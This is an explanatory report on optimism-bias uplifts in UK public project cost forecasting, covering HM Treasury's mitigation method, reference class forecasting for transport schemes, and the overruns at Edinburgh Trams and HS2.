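HM Treasury's worked example is a specialist hospital, which counts as a non-standard building. Its sponsor has worked on five of the causes.

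| Contributory factor | Weight | What the sponsor has done | Mitigation factor | Share of uplift removed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor contractor capabilities | 5% | Decided to consider only contractors that have built such a project before | 1.0 | 5% | £0 |
| Design complexity | 3% | Chosen a design that recently worked elsewhere, and hired key people behind it | 1.0 | 3% | £140,000 |
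| Inadequate business case | 23% | Followed official best practice, with more detail to come | 0.4 | 9.2% | £700,000 |
| Poor project intelligence | 6% | Researched current and future demand | 1.0 | 6% | £10,000 |
| Site characteristics | 1% | Chosen a site that the hospital trust has owned for 20 years and surveyed within the last five | 1.0 | 1% | £40,000 |

The reductions add up to 24.2%, which HM Treasury rounds to 24%. The remaining uplift is 51% × (1 − 0.24), or about 39%, so the forecast falls from £151m to £139m. Managing the risks costs £0.89m, which brings the total to £139.89m, about £11m less than the original forecast.

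The same method works for time, with a separate set of weights. The full uplift of 39% raises the hospital's planned 28 months to about 39. The same five measures reduce the uplift to 30%, which gives about 36 months.

The target for contract award is the lower bound of 4%, which would give a forecast of £111m if managing all the risks had cost £7m. To reach 4%, the sponsor must remove 92% of the original uplift. But external influences, such as the economy, new legislation and changing technology, account for 27% of the weight. A sponsor who had dealt perfectly with everything else would still have an uplift of 14%, and would have to claim to have dealt with about 70% of the external influences too.

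The historical record doesn't support such a low figure either. Even measured from contract award, Mott MacDonald's projects overran by 21% on average, well above any of the Treasury's lower bounds. Transport planners used a similar figure, adding 6% to late-stage estimates on top of their own risk allowance. In *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) found that this was too low and that the data did not support it.

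### Subtracting pounds instead of weights

In its June 2026 example, HM Treasury does the arithmetic differently. Spruce, the imaginary £100m infrastructure project, starts with an adjustment of £66m. Its planners identify a risk that would add £30m to the cost, and spend £10m on a measure that prevents it completely. They subtract the full £30m from the adjustment, leaving £36m, and add the £10m to the base estimate. The total falls from £166m to £146m.

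The example follows HM Treasury's 2026 Green Book, which tells officials to reduce the adjustment "in proportion to the level of risk prevented". Under the older method, the cut for dealing with a cause of overruns depends on how much that cause contributed to past overruns. Poor project intelligence, which includes inadequate ground investigation, has a weight of 9% for projects of Spruce's type, so dealing with it fully would remove £5.9m. Even dealing fully with the largest factor, an inadequate business case, would remove only £23.1m.

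With subtraction, the cut depends on the sponsor's own estimate of the risk it has prevented, so the sponsor gains by exaggerating that risk. Subtraction can also push the adjustment below zero. For example, three prevented risks of £30m each would take £90m off an adjustment of £66m.

HM Treasury does not say how likely Spruce's risk was. If it was certain to occur, subtracting £30m is correct. But the 66% is an average over past projects, many of which will have avoided any particular problem. The average therefore includes each risk only in proportion to how often it occurred, so preventing a risk that might never have happened should reduce the adjustment by less than the full cost of that risk.

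| Chance that the £30m risk would have occurred | Average saving | Adjustment left | Total, with £10m for prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £30m | £36m | £146m |
| 50% | £15m | £51m | £161m |
| 20% | £6m | £60m | £170m |

At a 20% probability, the prevention measure costs more than it saves on average, so the forecast should go up by £4m. Planners who followed the example would instead cut it by £20m. HM Treasury explains elsewhere in the manual how to multiply costs by their probabilities, and "level of risk" could mean the result. It also describes its examples as illustrative only, but an official in a hurry is likely to copy this one.

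### How optimism gets back in

The mitigation factors are judgements. HM Treasury scores the hospital's business case at 0.4 because it needs more detail, but gives no scale for distinguishing 0.4 from 0.8. A score of 0.8 would reduce the remaining uplift to 34% and lower the forecast by almost £5m.

A reviewer can easily check some of the sponsor's evidence by confirming who owns the site and reading the survey. But the top score for contractor capabilities is based on a plan for a tender that hasn't happened yet. Flyvbjerg and Budzier argue that such claims deserve suspicion because nobody can test them at the planning stage, before construction shows whether the mitigation worked.

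The sponsor also has a strong reason to score mitigation generously. HM Treasury advises approving bodies to let a project proceed if its remaining uplift is suitably low, and otherwise to withhold approval or attach conditions. High mitigation factors therefore help the project win approval as well as making it look cheaper.

Even honest scoring can produce uplifts that are too low. Some projects will be riskier than average, but a mitigation factor cannot be less than 0, so their uplifts cannot be raised above the average. If well-prepared projects get lower uplifts and badly prepared ones get the average, uplifts will be too low overall unless project management in general has improved.

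Defra's *Revisions to Economic Appraisal Procedures* (2003), the environment department's guidance for flood defences, dealt with this by letting planners adjust the uplift in both directions. They started at 60% for an early-stage scheme and could raise the weight of a risk category if the project was riskier than usual, for instance because it was innovative. To lower a weight, they generally had to point to "demonstrable action". In Defra's example, halving the 13% weight for environmental impact lowers the uplift only to 56%. Planners could not reduce the weights of the catch-all "other" categories.

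The average overrun comes from past projects whose sponsors also managed risks, for example by surveying sites and vetting contractors. Ordinary care therefore does not justify an uplift below that average. Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance on transport schemes similarly accepts a better-than-usual forecast only where risk management goes beyond what the average project did. *Optimism Bias and Contingency at Homes England* (Bartlett, Budzier and colleagues, 2024) advises England's housing agency to ask what a project is doing differently from its predecessors, and says that a project doing little differently should be expected to do no better than the median.

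### Who checks the reduction?

HM Treasury wants "clear and tangible evidence" of mitigation, and says someone independent should verify it before the sponsor reduces the uplift. It names the Gateway Review as one way to do this. Transport Scotland's *STAG Technical Database Section 13 Risk and Uncertainty* (2014) describes Gateway Reviews as independent reviews at up to six of a project's decision points. The reviewers look for evidence that the project has properly considered its risks before it moves to the next stage.

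That test is broader and easier than verifying a mitigation factor. A reviewer could reasonably pass a project with an excellent risk register and a sensible plan for every entry without deciding whether the mitigation factor for its business case should be 0.4 or 0.8.

Scottish transport planners have even more freedom. They must justify and document any reduction, and Transport Scotland comments on it, but the planners decide the final uplift. In England, the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* (2024) warns that bias can enter at every step of a sponsor's risk assessment, from listing the risks to combining their probabilities. Yet it asks sponsors of large schemes only to consider a fully independent review, though it says some uplift should remain however well the sponsor has identified the risks.

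Independent reviewers can also be optimistic. Flyvbjerg and Budzier think this is hard to prevent unless the review relies on data from finished projects instead of expert judgement. They mention that the Ministry of Defence has an independent service that assesses the cost estimates of all its projects. This is closer to the Pentagon's approach.

Transport Scotland suggests a simpler check. As planners learn more about a project, they should be able to identify and price risks that the uplift had covered without naming them. The agency therefore expects the risk-adjusted cost to rise, on average, as the uplift falls. If a sponsor cuts the uplift without adding to its risk allowance or spending anything on prevention, it has probably just made the forecast more optimistic.

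Nobody seems to have published an audit comparing how far sponsors reduced their uplifts with what their projects finally cost. Such a study would not be difficult, since it would need only the mitigation factors at approval, the base estimates and the final costs. If the factors reflect real reductions in risk, projects whose sponsors claimed to have removed 60% of the uplift should have overrun their base estimates by less than similar projects whose sponsors claimed 20%.

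The best-documented case is Edinburgh's tram line. Its planners cut the uplift from 44% to 24%, and the project then overran by 52% in real terms. One case cannot show how reductions perform on average. In 2013, ten years after the Treasury introduced the method, the National Audit Office reported that over-optimism persisted in government projects and often undermined their value for money. That finding doesn't show whether the reductions were to blame or whether officials had used the method properly.

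### Why let the uplift fall at all?

A fixed percentage would stop the sponsor from arguing the uplift down, but it would also penalise the sponsor for managing risks. Suppose the hospital's uplift had to stay at 51%. The £0.89m that the sponsor spent on managing risks would be added to the base estimate, and the uplift would apply to it too. The forecast would rise from £151m to £152.3m, so the hospital would look more expensive than if the sponsor had done nothing.

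Bartlett and colleagues see the same weakness in uplifts based only on past projects. Such uplifts treat every project as typical and do not give managers the information they need to reduce risk. A project team that assesses its own risks is more likely to take responsibility for them, though it may also underestimate them.

There is also a forecasting argument for reducing the uplift. A hospital with a proven design and a surveyed site is probably less likely to overrun than one with neither, and an estimate that ignores this wastes information. But it is hard to know how much less likely. Mott MacDonald's weights do not measure how much a particular precaution by the sponsor reduces an overrun.

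Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance allows reductions on much narrower grounds. Planners should generally wait to reduce the uplift until audits of finished projects show that overruns have come down. He makes an exception for a project whose budget already includes the cost of its risks, since a full uplift would count them twice. But the sponsor has to prove that the budget includes them, for example by showing a higher cost per mile than on earlier railways of the same kind. This is a good test because a sponsor who wants the project to look cheap has a reason not to raise the base estimate just to pass it.

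For projects already under way, he suggests reducing the uplift in proportion to the share of the budget spent, which requires no judgement. A 40% uplift would drop to 20% once half the budget had been spent. Sponsors cannot argue for a lower figure, but they also get no credit for preparation. The uplift can also fall too early if problems appear late, as they did on Crossrail.

A stricter version of the Treasury's method would give credit only for work that a reviewer can inspect. The hospital's sponsor could still claim credit for its site and design, but could claim it for an experienced contractor only after appointing one. Until then the uplift would be 41% instead of 39%, which would add about £2.5m to the forecast.

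## Reference class forecasting in UK transport

HM Treasury's generic table gives a single average overrun for each type of project. Since 2004 British transport planners have been able to use reference class forecasting, which draws on the whole distribution of errors in a reference class. A funder can decide what chance of overrun to accept and then look up the corresponding uplift. The theory comes from Kahneman and Tversky. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006) describes the first practical use, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh.

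### Ten overruns, three uplifts

The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects similar to the new one, plots the distribution of their overruns, and reads off the uplift that would limit the chance of an overrun to the level the funder accepts. Under Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance for the Department for Transport, the class should be broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison, and should normally include at least ten projects.

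Suppose ten finished bypasses had cost overruns of −5, 0, 5, 10, 15, 25, 35, 50, 80 and 160%, and a new bypass has a base estimate of £200m.

| Point in the distribution | Uplift | Estimate for the new bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Median (P50) | 20% | £240m |
| Mean | 37.5% | £275m |
| P80: covers eight of the ten | 50% | £300m |

The mean suits appraisal, in which officials compare a project's expected cost with its expected benefits. Unlike the median, it would also cover the total bill for a programme of such bypasses.

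The P80 suits the budget of a single project whose sponsor has no other source of money. If a ministry budgeted for ten such bypasses at the P80, it would set aside £250m more than it needed. Flyvbjerg also warns that managers who can see a generous reserve have less reason to control costs.

A class of ten is fragile. Without the bypass that overran by 160%, the mean would drop to 24% and the median to 15%.

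### The 2004 uplifts

Flyvbjerg's team had cost data on 353 projects. They rejected 85 because the data were poor. From the rest, they kept the 252 in Europe or North America. They compared each project's actual cost with its budget at the decision to build, in constant prices.

| Class | Projects | British projects | P50 | P80 | P90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 128 | 15% | 32% | 45% |
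| Rail | 46 | 3 | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| Fixed links (bridges and tunnels) | 34 | 4 | 23% | 55% | 83% |

For stations and computer systems, the guidance borrowed Mott MacDonald's ranges, which have no P-values.

To have an 80% chance of staying within budget, a sponsor would need to ask for £132m for a motorway estimated at £100m, and £471m for a metro estimated at £300m. The guidance gives £504m for the metro, but that is the figure for a 90% chance (P90).

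Almost all the evidence on railways came from abroad. Flyvbjerg found no significant difference between British and foreign rail projects, but he had just three British cases, so the test could have detected only a very large difference. He recommended repeating the test with more data.

### A larger database

The department later commissioned an update from a consultancy that holds an expanded version of Flyvbjerg's database. Oxford Global Projects (2020), in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*, reported these uplifts for the full business case, the stage closest to the decision to build:

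| Class | Projects, 2004 and 2020 | P50, 2004 and 2020 | P80, 2004 and 2020 | Mean, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 → 977 | 15% → 16% | 32% → 47% | 22% |
| Rail | 46 → 355 | 40% → 19% | 57% → 60% | 30% |
| Fixed links | 34 → 117 | 23% → 20% | 55% → 62% | 28% |

The P50 uplift for rail fell by about half, from 40% to 19%. A sponsor who wanted an even chance of keeping a railway estimated at £1bn within budget would have asked for £1.4bn under the old figures and £1.19bn under the new ones. The uplift fell even though the consultants had removed contingency from the original estimates, which should have made the measured overruns larger. The 46 railways in the first reference class probably had larger overruns than usual.

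The means in the table are trimmed to exclude the projects with the lowest and highest 5% of overruns. Oxford Global Projects recommends trimmed means for appraisal because a few extreme projects would otherwise push the uplift very high. But a funder has to pay for the extreme projects too. Leaving out the best and worst of the ten bypasses would cut the mean from 37.5% to 27.5%, and a ministry that budgeted for ten new ones on that basis would run £200m short.

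The update also gives uplifts for earlier stages. The P80 for rail is 121% at the strategic outline case, 77% at the outline business case and 60% at the full business case, while the P50 is 19% at all three. The consultants suggest that planners anchor on their first estimate, so the estimate for a typical project barely changes before approval. Major changes of scope affect only a minority of projects, which would explain why the uplift changes only in the upper tail.

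This pattern is less informative than it looks. Between the outline and full business cases, the P80 falls by exactly 17 percentage points for roads, rail, fixed links, buildings and rolling stock. Between the strategic and outline cases, it falls by exactly 44 points for all five. Five separate sets of projects would be very unlikely to produce identical drops, so the consultants probably estimated one adjustment for early stages and added it to every project type.

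Unlike the 2004 guidance, the update covers durations and benefits. It measures benefits by the number of passengers or vehicles in the first years after opening.

| Class | Mean duration overrun | P80 duration overrun | Mean benefit shortfall | Shortfall that 80% of projects stay within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20% | 57% | 5% | 35% |
| Rail | 28% | 61% | 25% | 64% |
| Fixed links | 17% | 40% | 13% | 47% |

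For railways, errors in forecasting costs and passenger numbers compound. Suppose a sponsor forecasts £2 of benefits for every £1 of cost. If the cost is 30% higher and the benefits fall by 25% along with passenger numbers, the return drops to about £1.15 for every £1 spent.

The figures for operating costs are unusable as printed. The average overrun is 70% for roads and 1% for rail in one table, but 23% for roads and 70% for rail in another. The underlying project list also has a Chinese expressway under rail and a Chinese railway under roads.

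### What sponsors have to do

The Department for Transport's May 2024 guidance requires sponsors to identify the project's type and stage, apply the matching uplift to the base estimate of capital cost, and test how the results change with other uplifts.

| Class | Strategic outline case | Outline business case | Full business case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 46% | 23% | 20% |
| Rail | 56% | 33% | 30% |
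| Fixed links | 55% | 32% | 28% |

These are the trimmed means from the 2020 update. The road figures come from 202 British projects, and the others from the worldwide classes. *Forthcoming change* (2026), the department's list of planned changes to match the latest Green Book, does not mention the uplifts.

Sponsors use these percentages only in the economic case, where they assess whether a project is worth its cost. For the financial case, which covers the money the project will need, the department prefers P-values from the project's own risk assessment. Officials therefore use the record of past projects to judge a project's value, but set its contingency using the sponsor's own model.

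Even in the economic case, sponsors can report the cost from their own risk assessment instead of the uplifted one. The department expects the uplifted cost to be higher and expects sponsors to usually choose it. Since 2021 sponsors have applied the uplift to the base estimate alone, so the two methods are now alternatives. If the two costs differ widely, the department suspects that the sponsor has misunderstood the risks.

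With enough evidence, a sponsor can use a lower uplift, but the department does not generally expect one below the figure for the next stage. For a road at the strategic stage, that minimum would be 23%, but the guidance's own example gives it as 46%.

The department has no standard uplift for benefits and asks sponsors to use sensitivity tests to examine optimism about demand. A railway's central forecast can therefore include a 30% allowance for cost overruns but no adjustment for the average 25% shortfall in passengers.

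The department also publishes the full distributions, which allow a more useful calculation than a single uplift. In one of its examples, a road at the outline stage has a base estimate of £95m and benefits of £200m. The 23% uplift brings the cost to £117m, so the benefits are 1.7 times the cost. The road would drop to a lower value-for-money category if its cost passed £133m, 40% above the base estimate, and the chance of that is about 26% according to the distribution. The 23% uplift is the P60 of the same distribution, so four in ten such roads would cost more than the appraisal assumed.

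### The dispute over the data

Peter Love, who studies construction projects, and his co-authors reject much of the research behind these uplifts. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked the methods of a 2002 study by Flyvbjerg and two colleagues. They also objected to its choice between "error or lie" as explanations for low estimates. In *On de-bunking 'fake news' in a post truth era* (2019), Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy rests on "methodological artifacts". The critics say that early baselines, changes of scope and biased samples inflate the measured overruns.

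Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in *On de-bunking "Fake News" in the post-truth era* (2019) that statistical errors were damaging research on the subject, and complained that Love's group had not answered their earlier criticisms. Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance addresses the three objections more directly.

Flyvbjerg accepts the point about early baselines and gives it as the main reason Mott MacDonald's averages were higher than his. He measures overruns from the decision to build, but where no estimate survived from that date, his team usually used a later one, which makes the overrun smaller. An early baseline is fine for setting an uplift as long as sponsors apply the percentage at the same stage. The official who approves a railway needs to know how much costs usually rise after approval, whether or not the contractor later keeps to its price.

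Flyvbjerg replies that planners should expect scope changes and allow for them, which works for budgets but less well for appraisal. If a £100m road ends up costing £130m, and £10m of the increase paid for a junction with its own benefits, officials should compare the original benefits with a cost of £120m. An uplift that includes the junction makes the road look worse than it was, so Love's objection is strong here.

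Flyvbjerg concedes that his team took whatever projects had usable data. He argues that this probably made the uplifts too low, since managers of the worst projects have reason to withhold their figures and others can choose the most flattering ones. The larger database, which isn't a random sample either, only partly supports this. The P80 rose for all three classes, but the P50 for rail halved, which suggests that the first sample overstated the typical railway's overrun.

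### Which class does a project belong to?

Sponsors can also argue over which class a project belongs to. The 2004 guidance treats a guided bus on wheels as a road scheme and one on tracks as a rail scheme. At the P50, a guided bus estimated at £100m would need a budget of £115m as a road scheme and £140m as a rail scheme. Flyvbjerg warned that any discretion of this kind could reintroduce optimism.

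A forecaster could also defend putting Crossrail in either the rail class or the fixed links class, because it is a railway but much of its new construction was tunnelling under London. The table applies the uplifts to Crossrail's December 2010 budget of £11.8bn, which excludes its risk allowance.

| Class | Projects | Crossrail's P50 | Crossrail's P80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, 2004 | 46 | £16.5bn | £18.5bn |
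| Fixed links, 2004 | 34 | £14.5bn | £18.3bn |
| Rail, 2020, worldwide | 355 | £14.0bn | £18.9bn |
| Rail, 2020, British only | 18 | £13.2bn | £19.8bn |
| Fixed links, 2020, worldwide | 117 | £14.2bn | £19.1bn |
| Fixed links, 2020, British only | 6 | £17.8bn | £24.4bn |

Across the reference classes, the P50 varies by £4.6bn and the P80 by £6.1bn. The highest figures come from a class of six bridges and tunnels, and Oxford Global Projects considers any class of fewer than 20 projects too small. Without the two small British classes, the P80s range from £18.3bn to £19.1bn, close to the outturn of £18.9bn. Budgeting at the remaining P50s would have left the project £2.4bn to £4.9bn short. The comparison with the outturn is rough because the uplifts are for constant prices. On this project, though, the choice between P50 and P80 mattered more than the choice between rail and tunnel classes.

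Small reference classes can also produce unstable estimates. In a study that Oxford Global Projects summarises, Koch and Sondergaard used nine offshore wind farms to forecast the cost of another, the London Array, and recommended adding 15% to its budget. Two years later, Koch used ten British wind farms and recommended adding 35–40% for a 70% chance of staying within budget. Part of the gap may come from different confidence levels.

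The *Transport Appraisal Review*, which an expert panel wrote for the department, calls optimism-bias estimates "of little value unless they accurately differentiate between projects". The panel wants estimates to reflect each project's geology, permissions and complexity. "Of little value" goes a little too far, since an average uplift still brings the estimated cost of a whole programme closer to the actual cost. But if officials raise the cost of every road by 20%, the roads stay in the same order of value for money, so the uplift can't help a minister choose between them.

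### Does the method forecast better?

Batselier and Vanhoucke's *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (2016) compared reference class forecasting with two common alternatives, Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management, on 56 construction projects. Earned value management updates the forecast from the work done and money spent so far. Reference class forecasting had the smallest average error for both cost and time. Of the four reference classes tested, which ranged from a whole sector to a single company, the single-company class gave the best cost forecasts.

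Bayram and Al-Jibouri studied a larger sample, 420 Turkish buildings. They calculated uplifts from three-quarters of the buildings and tested them on the rest, which was a fair test because the uplifts were not based on the outcomes used to check them. Oxford Global Projects reports that reference class forecasting was the most accurate method early on, when estimators had little more than a cost per square metre. Once the design was complete, simple regression and one other statistical technique did better.

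The gains from reference class forecasting can be modest. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam, in *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, asked 76 project managers what makes projects similar, then used their answers to group 52 real projects into classes. On average, the method improved forecasts by 4.3 percentage points for time and 2.6 for cost. Matching projects on five characteristics instead of one raised the gain in cost accuracy from 1.1 points to 3.8, but adding a sixth reduced it to 3.2, probably because the classes had become too small. When the researchers enlarged the uplifts to allow for the spread of past errors, the forecasts became worse than the original estimates. A P80 estimate would often do badly on a test like this too, because it is deliberately set higher than most outcomes.

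Some results count against reference class forecasting. On infrastructure projects in Saudi Arabia, a model that related overruns to their causes predicted costs more accurately than the method did. A study of 65 small projects at one chemical company concluded that the method suits only large projects of a uniform kind. Oxford Global Projects, which makes such forecasts, accepts that the method does better than others only with a large enough class of similar, sizeable projects. It recommends combining the method with estimates built up from the project's own details.

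The department could test its own uplifts against schemes approved since 2004. If the uplifts were right, about half of those schemes should have stayed within their P50 and about four in five within their P80. Its guidance instead cites studies of Turkish buildings, hydroelectric dams and Batselier and Vanhoucke's 56 projects as evidence of accuracy.

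## Edinburgh Trams and High Speed 2: overruns after an uplift

Edinburgh's trams were the first project to receive a reference class forecast, and they still ran far over budget. High Speed 2 (HS2), the railway under construction between London and Birmingham, is on course to overrun far too. Official guidance on optimism bias applied to both projects. In Edinburgh, the promoter chose a low uplift, argued it down and then dropped it. HS2's sponsors approved a budget well above their lowest estimate, but the margin was far too small.

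### Three uplifts for one tram

The promoter of Edinburgh Trams was tie, the city council's arm's-length delivery company. The UK government did not introduce an explicit adjustment for optimism bias until its 2003 Green Book. In its preliminary financial case, tie subtracted its own risk contingency from the optimism-bias uplift, as if the two covered the same thing.

*From Nobel Prize to project management* describes the 2004 forecast for Line 2, one of the two Edinburgh tram lines then planned. The base estimate was £255m. The promoter, tie, had added £64m (25%) for contingency and optimism bias, bringing the total to about £320m. The engineering firm Arup applied the Department for Transport's new rail uplifts of 40% and 57%, which gave a P50 of £357m and a P80 of £400m, the budgets estimated to have a 50% and 80% chance of being enough. The promoter's total was almost £40m below the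 P50.

For the tram project's 2005 business case, tie went back to Mott MacDonald's older table. A public inquiry under Lord Hardie, a retired judge, reported on the project in 2023. The report's chapter *Risk and optimism bias* calls tie's choice very surprising, because its risk manager had read the newer guidance. He had also noticed that the newer guidance required firm evidence for any reduction in the uplift, while the Treasury's did not.

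| Possible basis for the 2005 uplift | Uplift | Did the funding cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mott MacDonald, standard civil engineering | 44% | Yes |
| Department for Transport, rail, P80 | 57% | No |
| Mott MacDonald, non-standard civil engineering | 66% | No |

The company, tie, chose the 44% uplift. It said that Mott MacDonald had advised it to treat the tram as standard civil engineering, but Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that every project in that class was a road. The risk manager said in evidence that tie also avoided the higher uplift because it would have endangered the scheme or alarmed its funders. Whatever advice tie received, it had a strong reason to prefer the only class whose uplift fitted the available funding.

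### From an uplift to a risk register

The staff member responsible for each risk then judged how far the project had dealt with it, and on that basis tie lowered the uplift to 24%. Tie expected the uplift to reach zero by the time it signed the main construction contract. The final business case of December 2007 contained no allowance for optimism bias.

The estimate instead included a risk allowance of just under £49m, which tie had calculated from its own risk register by Monte Carlo simulation. The business case gave the allowance as 12% in one place and 15% in another, though £49m is only about 11% of the remaining £449m. The total was £498m, against available funding of £545m.

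The promoter defended this on two grounds. It believed it had eliminated optimism because it had put so much work into understanding the risks and was estimating so late in the project. It had also set the allowance at P90, which it considered stricter than the usual P80 plus an uplift. The second argument is flawed because choosing a higher percentile doesn't correct underestimated risks. If a team estimates every risk at half its true size, its P90 will also be half what it should be.

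Government reviewers had called tie's risk monitoring "impressive", and Flyvbjerg thought the work was similar to that on other projects, although he considered the resulting allowance unrealistically low. The business case said that tie had made the decision in consultation with Transport Scotland, the national transport agency. The inquiry found no record of the agency's approval and accepted an official's evidence that the agency had not endorsed the decision. But Lord Hardie agreed with Flyvbjerg that a natural reading of the guidance could lead planners to make improper reductions, and he recommended that governments revise it at least every five years.

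The risk register also depended on a plan that was already failing. Under that plan, tie would complete the design before fixing the price of the tramway, and move most of the underground pipes and cables before construction began. By October 2007, tie had admitted in its own draft business case that the design would be late. Managers believed they had passed the design risk to the contractors in a December agreement, but they had not. As with Sentinel's silos, a simulation could not correct for a false assumption in the plan it was based on.

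### Cutting the allowance to fit the budget

Prices rose as tie negotiated the contracts in early 2008. In February its managers offset a net increase of £18.65m by cutting the risk allowance from £49m to £30.3m, so the total stayed at £498m. They cut the allowance for procurement risks to zero while procurement was still under way. The risk manager, who had succeeded the one who worked on the uplift, objected by email that tie was reducing the allowance without having transferred or closed the risks.

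By the start of March, tie had also moved from P90 to P80, which lowered the required allowance from £31m to £28m. P80 would have been a normal choice at the outset, but switching to it late, without explaining the change to the council, made the project look cheaper although its risks had not fallen.

The contractors demanded more money just before signing in May. The budget rose by £4m to £512m, and tie covered part of the rest by cutting the risk allowance again. To do so, the risk manager typed fixed numbers over the formulas in the spreadsheet and cut the allowance for delay by £1.3m. He told colleagues that he had "pockled" the spreadsheet, a word that implies minor dishonesty, and that he doubted the council would notice.

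Optimism bias does not describe that last step well, because the people involved knew the figure did not come from the model. The problem at Edinburgh seems to have been honest over-confidence in 2007 and strategic misrepresentation in 2008. Better data might have changed the 2007 decision, but only someone outside tie with access to the working spreadsheet could have caught the misrepresentation in 2008.

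### A shorter line for more money

The finished line was 8.7 miles long, according to IBTimes UK's *Edinburgh Tram Report Speaks of 'Poor Management And Abdication Of Responsibility'* (2023), and ran from the airport only as far as York Place in the city centre. The Independent's *Edinburgh tram scheme had ‘litany of avoidable failures’, inquiry finds* (2023) gives the previously accepted cost as £776m and the inquiry's best estimate as £835.7m, which includes borrowing, compensation and outstanding claims.

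In cash terms, the overrun against the £512m budget at contract signing is 52% on the lower figure and 63% on the higher one. Both percentages understate the overrun, because the budget was for a longer line than the one built.

The next table applies the uplifts to £449m, the 2007 estimate without its risk allowance. The comparison is rough because the uplifts exclude inflation and because Mott MacDonald meant its starting percentages for an earlier stage.

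| Allowance added to £449m | Budget |
|---|---|
| The 2007 risk allowance, about 11% | £498m |
| tie's reduced uplift, 24% | £557m |
| Rail P50, 40% | £629m |
| tie's original uplift, 44% | £647m |
| Rail P80, 57% | £705m |
| Non-standard civil engineering, 66% | £745m |

Even the budget with the highest uplift would not have covered the project's £776m cost. But every uplift in the table, including the 24% that tie had already argued down, would have taken the budget over the £545m of funding, so the council would have had a warning before anyone signed a contract.

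The inquiry reached a similar conclusion about the risk allowance. Restoring the sums that tie removed in 2008 would have covered only a small part of the overrun. But if councillors had been given an honest account of the risks, they might have ordered more checks, paid a higher initial price for a safer contract, or approved a smaller scheme. Lord Hardie acknowledged that this was speculation.

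Three of the usual explanations therefore apply to Edinburgh: the promoter used the wrong class, removed the uplift too early, and priced an unfinished design. Pricing an unfinished design probably cost the most. The overrun was about £50m on moving the pipes and cables, for which tie had budgeted £51.5m and a risk allowance of £11.5m.

An uplift would not have fixed the contract either. Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram* reports that the inquiry identified the infrastructure contract as the principal cause of the failure, because its terms led to disputes that stopped work. It also reports that Scottish ministers had removed important safeguards by telling Transport Scotland to scale back its involvement. The Scottish Government's *Edinburgh Tram Inquiry report Transport Secretary statement* instead emphasises that nine of the inquiry's ten headline causes concern the council and tie, and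 only one concerns the ministers.

### HS2's estimates in order

HS2 is harder to judge because the project has changed so much. The Department for Transport sponsors it and HS2 Ltd, a public company, is building it. Phase 1 runs from London to Birmingham. Phase 2 would have continued to Manchester and Leeds, but the government cancelled it in October 2023. The Phase 1 figures below come from the National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026).

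| Date and estimate | What it covers | Price year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, government budget | Whole network, without trains | 2011 | £42.6bn, including £14.4bn of contingency |
| Early 2020, Oakervee review for the government | Whole network | 2019 | Up to about £106bn |
| 2020, range at approval | Phase 1 | 2019 | £35bn–£45bn |
| 2020, approved funding | Phase 1 | 2019 | £44.6bn |
| 2023, range after the cancellation | Phase 1 | 2019 | £45bn–£54bn |
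| May 2026, range as announced | Phase 1 | Mixed | £87.7bn–£102.7bn |
| May 2026, the same range converted | Phase 1 | 2019 | £70.9bn–£82.2bn |

The "mixed" price base counts spending up to September 2025 at the prices of the time and later spending at 2025 prices. HS2 Ltd is aiming for £93.2bn, which is within the announced range.

The fairest baseline for measuring HS2's overrun is the £44.6bn figure for Phase 1, because the government approved it when it gave HS2 Ltd notice to proceed with construction. Against that baseline, the forecast overrun is between 59% and 84% in constant 2019 prices, or 97% to 130% without adjusting for inflation. The latest estimate is up to 141% higher than the 2013 budget, but that budget was for a much longer railway and used prices from 14 years earlier.

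The National Audit Office says costs have more than doubled, based on the low ends of the 2020 range and the new one. The high end rose by 83%. These figures are all forecasts, because the full line will not open before 2040.

Phase 1 still carries some of the costs of the cancelled Phase 2. The National Audit Office's *HS2 update following cancellation of Phase 2* (2024) explains that the department stops unneeded work only where stopping is cheaper than carrying on. Builders will therefore complete every platform at Birmingham Curzon Street, although some will not open as part of HS2. The scope may also grow again, as *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link* (Vickers, 2026) reports that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to bring back the route to Manchester. Any such line will need its own baseline so that the Phase 1 overrun can still be measured.

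HS2's forecasters underestimated both the cost of Phase 1 and the uncertainty in their estimates. The 2023 cost range began where the 2020 range ended, and the 2026 range begins almost £17bn above the top of the 2023 range. If the early ranges had reflected the real uncertainty, later estimates should usually have fallen inside them.

### Would a bigger uplift have been enough?

The approved £44.6bn was 27% above the bottom of the 2020 range. If that bottom figure, £35bn, is treated as a base estimate, the uplifts for a full business case give these results in 2019 prices:

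- rail P50 from the 2020 update, 19%: £42bn
- rail mean, 30%: £46bn
- rail P80, 60%: £56bn
- Mott MacDonald's figure for non-standard civil engineering, 66%: £58bn

By this calculation, the government approved roughly the average uplift for a railway, and the cost is on course to far exceed the P80. It would have taken an uplift of 103% to reach the bottom of the new range and 135% to reach the top. If the £35bn already included some allowance for risk, the true figures are higher.

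One uplift in the 2020 update does give a figure inside the new range. The P80 for a railway at the strategic outline case, the earliest stage, is 121%, which gives £77bn. HS2 was officially two stages past that point in 2020. But its chief executive, Mark Wild, concluded in March 2025 that construction had begun too soon, and the National Audit Office names immature design as one reason why the stations at Curzon Street and Old Oak Common have more than doubled in cost. Sponsors choose an uplift by the business case they have reached, which is a poor guide to how much of the design is finished. HS2's business case seems to have been well ahead of its design.

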